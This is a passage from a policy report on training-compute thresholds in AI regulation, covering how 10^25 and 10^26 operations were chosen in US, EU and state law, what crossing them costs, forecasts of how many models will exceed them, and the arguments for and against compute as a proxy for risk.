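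| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is using large amounts of computing | Near-term | Providers would have to coordinate |
| Power monitoring | Rough amount of computing at a site | Usable now for rough estimates | Can't alone tell AI training from work such as climate simulation |
| Counters built into chips | Operations performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype for this purpose |

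Cloud providers already keep billing records, so using them to check training runs needs little new technology. The records can show that a developer stayed below a threshold more reliably than they can show that it crossed one. At 16-bit precision, an H100 running at 60% of its peak speed would need about 46 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. A customer that had bought 20 million chip-hours could not have reached that total even at full peak speed. A customer that had bought 80 million might have reached it, or might have used half of them for experiments and for running finished models. Providers could also warn customers as their chip-hours approached a set fraction of a threshold, without seeing their data or code.

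Recognition software can help determine what the chips were doing. In the tests Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. None of these methods has yet proved reliable against a company that tries to deceive.

Inspectors could also check the training run itself. A developer could save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector could then rerun a few short stretches of training and check whether each leads from one saved copy to the next. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Three include rerunning declared work, and four include cryptographic proof of training, which is meant to confirm what a developer ran without exposing its secrets. Ansari places cryptographic proof among the least mature methods.

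Counters in the chips would measure a training run's total computation most directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but the company designed them for finding faults, not for producing evidence a regulator could rely on. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, and that it would be another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. If the companies began now, regulators could not depend on such counters before the middle of 2032.

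## Why the lines were drawn at 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The two main compute thresholds date from late 2023. President Biden's order set 10^26 operations on October 30, and EU negotiators settled on 10^25 on December 8. Five factors can raise or lower such a threshold: the size of the largest models at the time, the cost of a training run, the number of companies a regulator can oversee, the burden on small firms, and bargaining or copying between governments. American officials said publicly that they had looked at existing models. The evidence for the other factors is more indirect, and for the EU's threshold it is mostly circumstantial.

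### The executive order aimed at the next generation of models

When Executive Order 14110 came out, GPT-4 was the most capable model available to the public, and training it had taken about a fifth of the computation set as the new threshold. TIME reported that a Biden administration official had told a briefing that the threshold would exclude current models but probably cover the next generation. Its source was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who attended the briefing. CIO Dive similarly quotes a senior official as saying that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market".

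At the time, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was doubling every six months. A fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings, or 14 months, so counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, its successor might have crossed the threshold around May 2024. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the executive order a month earlier, although xAI probably did most of the training while it still applied.

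A threshold above every existing model was also easy for companies to accept. The Understanding AI article *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* pointed out that the developers most likely to reach 10^26 first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test models before deploying them.

The officials' remarks explain why the threshold lies above GPT-4, but not why it is 10^26 rather than, say, 5 x 10^25. They mention neither the cost of a run nor the number of companies. The simplest guess is that officials wanted a round number a little above the frontier.

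### How 10^26 reached the state laws

California Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 4, 2024, three months after the order, with the same threshold. He later wrote SB 53, from which New York and Illinois took their definitions. CSIS calls the order's figure the reference point for most state bills. It also reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their work, and that many civil society organisations took part in both the state bills and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, also vice-chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU code.

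States copied the federal threshold of 10^26 operations after the largest training runs had grown. In October 2023, the threshold was five times the largest known training run. By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, it was about a fifth of the largest, Grok 4. Federal officials had chosen the threshold to spare the models that existed in 2023, but it now covered some newer ones. That may suit a state that wants to regulate today's leading companies, but it happened because training runs had grown.

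Copying the threshold lets a developer make one calculation for all three states, but it also means that nobody has to reconsider the figure. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the 10^26 threshold was supposed to rise over time so that it affected only a few systems. The Commerce Department could have raised it under the executive order, but in the three states only the legislature can. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California's working group that any threshold will become obsolete, and recommended definitions that officials can update quickly and easily.

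### How the EU settled on 10^25

The EU's 10^25 threshold arose from a dispute over whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model. The Council, which represents the member states, had proposed rules only for high-risk uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that a developer could have escaped regulation under the Council's approach by forbidding those uses in its terms. France and Germany then opposed any rules for these models because they feared the rules would hurt their own companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. A summary on JD Supra says Italy also objected.

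The compromise was to create two tiers of duties. Every provider would have light duties, which met part of Parliament's demand, and only providers of the most powerful models would have heavy ones. The threshold then determined how many companies had the heavy duties.

According to Morrison Foerster, drafts from before the final deal already contained 10^25. Kutterer worked from a leaked compromise text that Spain, then chairing the Council, circulated on December 7. The European Commission's own proposal, which had guided the negotiators, was not public. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Kutterer gives a reason for the number. CSIS describes the American threshold as a benchmark for the EU negotiators, but they chose a figure ten times lower.

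The best clue to why the threshold was set at 10^25 is which models existed in December 2023. The threshold was about half of GPT-4's estimated total, and experts told Fortune (2023) that GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically meet it. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high because it covered only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others. Epoch AI's later estimates largely support that count, with GPT-4 at 2.1 x 10^25 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 x 10^25. The American start-up Inflection reported a figure exactly at the threshold for its Inflection-2 model.

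All of these models were American, so on the day of the deal the heavier duties would have fallen on a few American companies and apparently on no European one. This is consistent with France and Germany having bargained for a high threshold, but it doesn't prove that they did. If the threshold was meant to spare European companies, it didn't do so for long. Epoch AI's list, whose newest models date from about mid-2025, includes two from the French company Mistral, at roughly 1.1 x 10^25 and 2.1 x 10^25 operations.

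### What the thresholds cost to cross

The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example uses about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate, 10^25 operations cost $13.9 million. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.6 x 10^25 operations, which would cost $50 million at this rate, and Dario Amodei has said that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

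SB 1047 is the clearest evidence that lawmakers thought about cost. Its two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million, nearly coincide at $2 an hour, so its drafters may have seen them as two descriptions of the same run. They would not have coincided for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the computing speed a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If rental prices followed that trend, the two tests would separate like this:

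| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 10^25 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | $13.9 million | 7.2 x 10^25 |
| 1 | $107 million | $10.7 million | 9.4 x 10^25 |
| 2 | $82 million | $8.2 million | 1.2 x 10^26 |
| 3 | $63 million | $6.3 million | 1.6 x 10^26 |
| 5 | $37 million | $3.7 million | 2.7 x 10^26 |

A fixed compute threshold therefore gets cheaper to cross every year, so smaller companies can reach it, while a fixed cost threshold stays at $100 million. After five years, a developer could have trained a model with 2.6 x 10^26 operations without being covered by SB 1047. The trend describes the purchase price of chips, so rental prices may not follow it exactly. Epoch AI noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and a shortage can keep rental prices high.

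Cheaper chips explain only a small part of why the largest models outgrow a fixed number. In Epoch AI's projections, spending on the cluster for the largest run grows about threefold a year, the computing speed a dollar buys 1.3-fold, and the length of the run 1.13-fold. Together they give

3 x 1.3 x 1.13 = 4.4

which is close to the growth of 4.6-fold a year that Epoch AI assumes for training compute. Most of the increase comes from companies spending more. A cost threshold would therefore have fallen behind as well, though more slowly. Over two years, the largest run's compute would grow 21-fold and its spending ninefold.

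For a leading company, $139 million is now a minor expense. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI, so a run at this price would have used nearly a third of that. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, so the same run would have equaled about 1.3 days of computing spending.

### Small firms and the regulator's workload

A high threshold protects small firms because few of them can afford to cross it. Belfield argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model. If compliance cost $1 million, it would equal 0.7% of the cost of a training run at 10^26 operations and 7% at 10^25. If computing prices fell as in the table, these shares would rise to about 3% and 27% after five years. A fixed threshold could therefore eventually burden firms that its drafters meant to exempt.

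The history of SB 53 shows that California's legislators had this in mind. CSIS quotes a clause, later dropped, that required the attorney general to report to the legislature if "less well-resourced developers" might create substantial catastrophic risk. Even then, the attorney general could not have treated them as large developers without a new law. The final act protects small firms mainly through its $500 million revenue test, so the compute threshold no longer has to be high enough to exclude every start-up.

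A higher threshold also gives the regulator fewer cases. Belfield thought that governments could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year. A small office could closely follow the resulting 5 to 20 runs a year. But Belfield was arguing for a system of regulation, and does not report that any government counted companies before choosing 10^26. The officials quoted in 2023 did not say how many companies they expected to supervise.

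### How many models cross each threshold

Each tenfold drop in a threshold brings in many more models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, the EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model. At about the same time, it listed 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. A year later, CSIS counted fewer, about 18 models, including three above 10^26, so the two counts must use different criteria.

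The estimates behind these counts are rough. Only nine of the 33 models have what Epoch AI calls a high-precision estimate, and eight have no figure. Epoch AI included those eight because of their performance and their developers' resources. It estimated many others from their test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 x 10^25 operations this way, and an error of that size would mean the true figure could be as low as 2.9 x 10^25 or as high as 1.4 x 10^26. CSIS counts the same model as above 10^26.

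Secrecy also lowers the counts, because the charts in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* show only models that Epoch has estimates for, and leading developers have published fewer training details in recent years. The charts also omit models that companies keep for internal use, although the state laws can cover a developer before it releases anything.

The CSIS list may be far from complete. It has three models, all from xAI and OpenAI, and none from Anthropic. Yet Anthropic has written a safety document to comply with SB 53, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it. In an older list, Epoch AI estimated Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 x 10^26 operations but marked the figure as speculative.

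Secrecy may be only part of the explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that big companies have put much of their computing into experiments and more efficient methods instead of single huge runs. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals. If developers gain more from experiments than from size, the true number of models above 10^26 may also have grown slowly.

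### The forecast of 200 models by 2030

A widely used forecast, from the May 2025 Epoch AI study that supplied the price trend above, puts about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The study projects the largest training run of each year from spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then distributes that year's other models below the largest one, following the pattern of 2010 to 2024, when a few models were close to the largest and many were far smaller. Finally, it samples models from this distribution and counts those above the threshold. In the forecast, the total number of notable models rises by 18% a year.

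Two alternative scenarios change the spending, the total number of models and how many of them come close to the largest:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

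The spread is wide, partly because of the researchers' judgement. They asked 13 colleagues for forecasts and chose scenarios roughly in line with the answers. They also cut the median spending figure from $300 billion when the first version implied an implausible demand for electricity. The study counts a model and its later variants as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. A law that treated each variant separately would cover more models.

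The number of publicly known models above 10^26 operations is well below the forecast. The median scenario had ten by the start of 2026, but CSIS found three in May. Growth of 4.6-fold from Grok 3 would have produced a run of about 2 x 10^27 operations by February 2026, but the largest that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, at a quarter of that. Either secrecy or a real slowdown could explain these shortfalls, and public data can't show which.

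Even the conservative scenario would change a regulator's job. In the median scenario, the total rises from 80 models at the start of 2028 to 235 two years later. That is nearly 80 new models a year, compared with the 5 to 20 training runs implied by Belfield's figures. Epoch AI concludes that a government would need either more staff or a threshold that moves. The number of companies, which the study does not forecast, might grow much less than the number of models. This matters because a developer writes one safety framework for all its models. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would delay the increase by only about a year, and the median scenario has more than 100 models above that level by 2030.

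### Thresholds in treaty proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* lists the thresholds in four proposals for international agreements. Three start at 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold for its heavier duties and a tenth of the American states' threshold. The fourth, Scher's, starts at 10^22, below the EU's thresholds. The table names each proposal by its lead author. The last column gives the cost of the smallest run that each proposal would regulate or ban, at the rate of $139 million for 10^26 operations.

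| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing from | Ban above | Cost of the smallest run affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^22 | 10^24 | $13,900 |
| Al Ramiah | None | 10^25 | $13.9 million |
| Miotti | 10^25 | 10^27 | $13.9 million |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | $13.9 million |

Scher's proposal is the strictest. It would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform 10^22 operations in 18 days. Training GPT-3, which took 3 x 10^23 operations, would have needed monitoring, and nobody could train a new model of GPT-4's size. Aguirre's proposal would also ban clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. Biden's order only required the owners of such clusters to report them.

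These proposals aim to prevent dangerous systems from being built, while the state laws mostly require large companies to document what they build. Missing a model is therefore a more serious failure under a treaty, and this favours a low threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering it. Epoch AI cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 x 10^25 in three years at the slow rate and 6.7 x 10^23 at the fast one. Scher's threshold for a ban would still cover the model at the slow rate. At the fast rate, only the monitoring rule would apply.

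A low threshold makes enforcement a much larger task. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 sites above a hundredth of that size. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no cooling equipment that a satellite could pick out, so inspectors would have to trace the chips from the factory.

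## Whether training compute identifies the most dangerous models

All these thresholds assume that the size of a training run is a guide to how dangerous the resulting model will be. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend that assumption at length, and Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI make a similar case. The argument has four premises:

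- More training compute produces a more capable model.
- A model with more general capability also has more dangerous capabilities.
- A developer can calculate training compute before releasing the model.
- Only a few organisations can afford very large training runs.

Training compute predicts capability well among models built by the same methods at about the same time. It becomes a worse predictor as methods improve, and it is of little use for small models built for a single purpose.

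### From compute to capability

The main evidence that compute produces capability comes from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss falls smoothly as developers increase compute, model size and training data together. OpenAI fitted such a formula to smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

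A lower loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 x 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Pistillo and colleagues reply that a nearly correct answer is often useless, so the jump still matters. A modest increase in compute can therefore abruptly change what a model can do, and the compute total doesn't show where the change will come.

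Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested the link across many tasks. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe. Within a family, the score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. On average, ten times the compute added

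0.168 x ln(10) = 0.39 points

The relationship between training compute and scores is less consistent across models from different developers and years. The scores below come from the same study, and the compute figures are the estimates given earlier.

| Model | Training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 x 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6 x 10^25 to over 10^26 (estimates differ) | 2.09 |
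| Grok 4 | About 5 x 10^26 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |

GPT-5, released in 2025, scored highest despite using less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If the Llama trend applied, reaching GPT-5's score with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 500 times GPT-4's compute, or 10^28 operations. A threshold of 2 x 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5.

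### The same capability for less compute

Researchers call this kind of saving "algorithmic progress", although better training data probably accounts for much of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The comparison implies the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

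Estimates of the general rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. In February 2026 Ho, who led that study, raised the estimate to about tenfold to account for post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and 50. The highest estimate, 60-fold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the models trained with the least compute catch up with a capability that another model has already reached.

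Most of these figures come from comparing published models, whose training compute is often an estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, removed recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. They also found that the Transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew with scale, from about sixfold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 x 10^16. Epoch AI calculates that the results, extended to 10^23 operations, imply a saving of about 2.2-fold a year.

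If that pattern holds, developers with large budgets gain the most from better methods, and small developers catch up more slowly than the higher estimates suggest. This would favour compute thresholds, because the biggest spenders would stay ahead. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and applying the results to training runs of 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000.

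The time it takes for a capability that needs 10^26 operations to become reproducible with 10^25 is

years = ln(10) / ln(yearly saving)

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as converted by Epoch AI | 2.2-fold | 34 months |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
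| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The tenfold estimate seems the best one to plan with, because it is recent and includes post-training. At that rate, a developer could reproduce a model just above California's threshold with compute at the EU's threshold about a year later. A reproduction could fall outside California's law much sooner, because after about two weeks a developer could match a model trained with 1.1 x 10^26 operations using fewer than 10^26.

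How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. Better methods also help the companies with the most compute, so the largest runs still tend to produce some of the strongest models of their year. A legislature worried about abilities that no model has shown before can reasonably keep watching those runs. Its task is harder if it is worried about one particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, because that ability can be just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute. Pistillo and colleagues hope that society can prepare defences before the ability spreads. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, however, the compute needed to produce the ability falls by nine-tenths in only 12 months.

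### From general capability to danger

Heim and Koessler themselves call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect and the errors accumulate. If each of the three correlations were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, compute's correlation with risk would be 0.8 x 0.8 x 0.8, or about 0.5. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

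There is fair evidence that general capability carries over to particular skills. Ho and colleagues found that their single score explained 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The unexplained variation matters because companies specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but below it in software engineering, 164 to 167. A regulator worried about cyberattacks might care more about the software engineering scores. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so they are only an indirect guide to how a model would perform at a dangerous task.

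Models built for biology are the clearest exception. Heim and Koessler distinguish specialised tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, from language models trained on large amounts of biological data. The specialised tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, and their abilities depend much more on data quality. Researchers have not established reliable scaling laws for them. At the earlier rate of $139 million for 10^26 operations, a run a hundredth that size would cost $1.39 million, which many universities and small companies could afford.

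Lawmakers have tried lower thresholds for such models, including the 10^23 operations in President Biden's order. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes a Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI that uses 10^24 for these models and 10^25 for others. A lower threshold covers more tools, but without a scaling law it doesn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The three state laws don't address this problem because they cover only general-purpose models.

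Bommasani and colleagues add that models for different kinds of data, such as text and video, use vastly different amounts of compute. Training compute also doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how many people depend on it. A model that stays in a laboratory has the same training compute as an identical one that runs hospital equipment.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning and computing during use

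Distillation lets a small model benefit from compute that its developer didn't use. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97% of a larger language model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A company that did equally well with a model of 3 x 10^26 operations would need only 9 x 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold before counting any compute used to generate synthetic data. DistilBERT copied a model that was tiny by current standards, so the same ratio may not hold today. Someone has to train the larger model first, and a compute threshold covers that developer, but it may not cover a competitor that trains a small model on the outputs.

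Reinforcement learning and other post-training methods can also add more capability than their compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such methods improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to 20 would, though fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as many operations as pre-training. By those estimates, a model pre-trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26. The state laws count reinforcement learning, but they count each operation equally, however much capability it adds.

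In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected these improvements to have a limit, and doubted that they would let a model skip several generations of scaling. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, advice that now looks dated. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. In Ho and colleagues' data, the rate of progress at the frontier almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

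Developers and users can also add capability after training, by spending more computation on each answer. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts from which a checking program picks one that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 - (1 - p)^n

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 88% chance of solving it within 20 attempts, while one that solves it one time in 10,000 has a 0.2% chance. Repetition therefore helps most when training has already given the model a reasonable chance of success on each attempt and someone can recognise a correct answer.

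The extra computation is cheap compared with training. A model with a trillion parameters performs about 2 x 10^18 operations to write a million tokens, which costs around $3 at the rate used for training. Twenty attempts of that length would cost about $56. Serving a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real cost would be higher, but an individual could still easily afford it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

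Computation at the time of use does not add to the training total. Ansari (2026) compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary arrangements in *Beyond Training*, and found that none places a duty on this computation. The three state laws do require large developers to report on risks from using models internally, but only training compute and revenue determine who must report.

Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 when it makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, provides some real evidence. It scored 2.16 on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly above the much larger GPT-4.5, although it's impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer answers.

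A law could directly regulate the computation used to run models. Ansari assesses 20 methods for monitoring or controlling this computation, and the technology underlying 15 of them is already in commercial products. None would be adequate against a government determined to evade them, and monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

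### What developers know in advance and who can pay

The premise that training compute can be measured early is the best supported, since developers already estimate a large run's compute when they set its budget. That estimate is still incomplete, because the company may later add more post-training, and users may give the model tools or let it use more compute to answer.

Few organisations can yet afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But the price of reaching a dangerous capability matters more than the price of one large run, and it falls much faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, a threefold reduction each year.

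### The critics' case

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, asked whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute, as a legal threshold seems to imply. A small model with good data, careful post-training and time to reason can outperform a large one, so the relationship between compute and risk keeps shifting and sometimes reverses. A threshold based on the models of 2023 would then identify models that were expensive to train in 2023 rather than the dangerous models of later years. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy guide based on the essay, adds that regulators who concentrate on such models may neglect existing harms.

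Much of the later evidence supports Hooker. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and reasoning models changed how much capability a given training run could produce. Hooker's argument is less convincing against using compute to find the strongest new models, because the largest developers also benefit from better methods and usually have more compute to apply them.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers writing in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argue that any such threshold will cover some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard Transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also worry that a developer might choose a design because it uses few operations, or stop training just below the threshold and release a less reliable model.

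The second worry seems small at present. A leading company that stopped training at 10^26 operations would lose much more from weaker performance than it would save by not writing a safety framework. The worry would become more serious if crossing the threshold meant waiting months for a licence.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. A law based on size could therefore miss them while "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". The biological tools described above fit his point about smaller models well, as do distilled models.

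Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and does no more than SB 1047 to cover small specialised models. The main difference is that SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing some models. An inaccurate threshold does less damage when crossing it has lighter consequences, which makes his signing of SB 53 easier to reconcile with his veto of SB 1047.

### Compute as a first filter

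Defenders of compute thresholds likewise treat them as a first step. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Under Heim and Koessler's proposal, a developer that crosses the threshold must notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results determine which safeguards the law requires. The developer may have to take some precautions before the results are in, such as protecting the weights from theft, but could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless.

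On this basis, they reply that Hooker's essay raises real problems but pays too little attention to what a threshold is for. A filter only has to be inexpensive, available early and more accurate than chance, and they think no other available measure meets those conditions as well. They also argue that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. Rules on discrimination should depend on how a system is used, and copyright rules should apply to models of every size.

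They propose that the less accurate a measure is, the lighter and more reversible its consequences should be. The EU broadly follows this principle by letting a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The state laws offer no such exemption, but they mainly require large developers to examine their own models, which is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. A licence to train that depended on compute alone would go against the principle, because an official could stop a run before anyone had evidence about the model. The principle would allow a rule that used compute to decide which developers must submit to inspection and evidence of danger to decide whether to stop them.

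Using a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by testing, addresses the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. A company that trains a harmless model above the threshold does some extra paperwork and testing, and further scrutiny can correct the mistake. The approach is much less effective against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never reaches the tests that could identify it. Heim and Koessler suggest other laws for specialised models and a threshold set perhaps ten times lower to allow for future post-training. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, that margin would last about 12 months.

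### Which error grows

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and regulators leave the threshold there. The table shows the compute and money needed to reproduce the capability at two rates of algorithmic progress. Its cost figures start at $139 million and use the earlier assumption that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year.

| Years from now | Compute at 3-fold a year | Cost | Compute at 10-fold a year | Cost |
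|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $139 million | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.3 x 10^25 | $36 million | 10^25 | $10.7 million |
| 2 | 1.1 x 10^25 | $9.1 million | 10^24 | $820,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 x 10^24 | $2.3 million | 10^23 | $63,000 |

The last row of the faster case may overstate how far the cost falls, because Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods save less at smaller scales. But even at the slower rate, the cost falls by three-quarters in the first year. As efficiency improves, a fixed threshold misses more models with the dangerous capability, and their developers have smaller budgets and probably smaller safety teams.

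The number of models above the threshold will probably grow too, as the earlier forecast of 200 models by 2030 suggests, but mainly because companies will spend more on training. Some will be routine products that pose little risk, which the threshold will wrongly include. Better efficiency doesn't make this error worse in the same way, because it makes a model trained with 10^26 operations more capable than one trained with the same compute today, and so less likely to be harmless.

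Raising the threshold would spare more routine models but miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Lowering it to keep up with a tenfold annual saving in compute would bring it to 10^23 in three years, a level that hundreds of models had already passed by 2025. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall, because better defences could make a given capability less dangerous over time. A regulator would need evidence about defences as well as compute to decide which way to move the threshold.

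## Thresholds based on company size, tested capability or official designation

A legislature that doubts training compute is a good threshold can instead decide whom a law covers by company size, the model's test results, a score for how well it predicts text, or an official's judgement of the particular model. Three hypothetical developers show how much the choice matters. In these examples, computing again costs $2 per chip-hour.

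Elm is a start-up with $30 million in annual revenue. Its model took only 9 x 10^24 operations to train, at a computing cost of $12.5 million, but high-quality data and reinforcement learning have made it very good at breaking into computer systems. Fir is a supermarket group with $20 billion in revenue. It spends $400 million a year on AI research, and its general-purpose model took 1.2 x 10^26 operations to train but is mediocre. Gorse is an AI laboratory with $2 billion in revenue and $5 billion in annual research spending. Its best model took 6 x 10^25 operations to train, more than any of its others. That model is as good at hacking as Elm's, and only Gorse's own staff use it.

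| Threshold | Elm: cheap, capable model | Fir: rich company, weak model | Gorse: powerful internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 10^26 operations, then $500 million in revenue | No duties | All duties | No duties |
| $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's June framework: 10^25 operations, plus AI revenue or research spending | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
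| Executive Order 14409's cyber test | Covered if Elm submits the model | Not covered | Covered if Gorse submits the model |
| A limit on perplexity | Probably missed | Probably not covered | Covered if Gorse has agreed to the limit and the score is low enough |
| EU rules: 10^25 operations or designation | Covered if the Commission designates it | Covered, but Fir can contest this | Probably outside the rules until Gorse offers the model in the EU |

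### Regulating the company instead of the model

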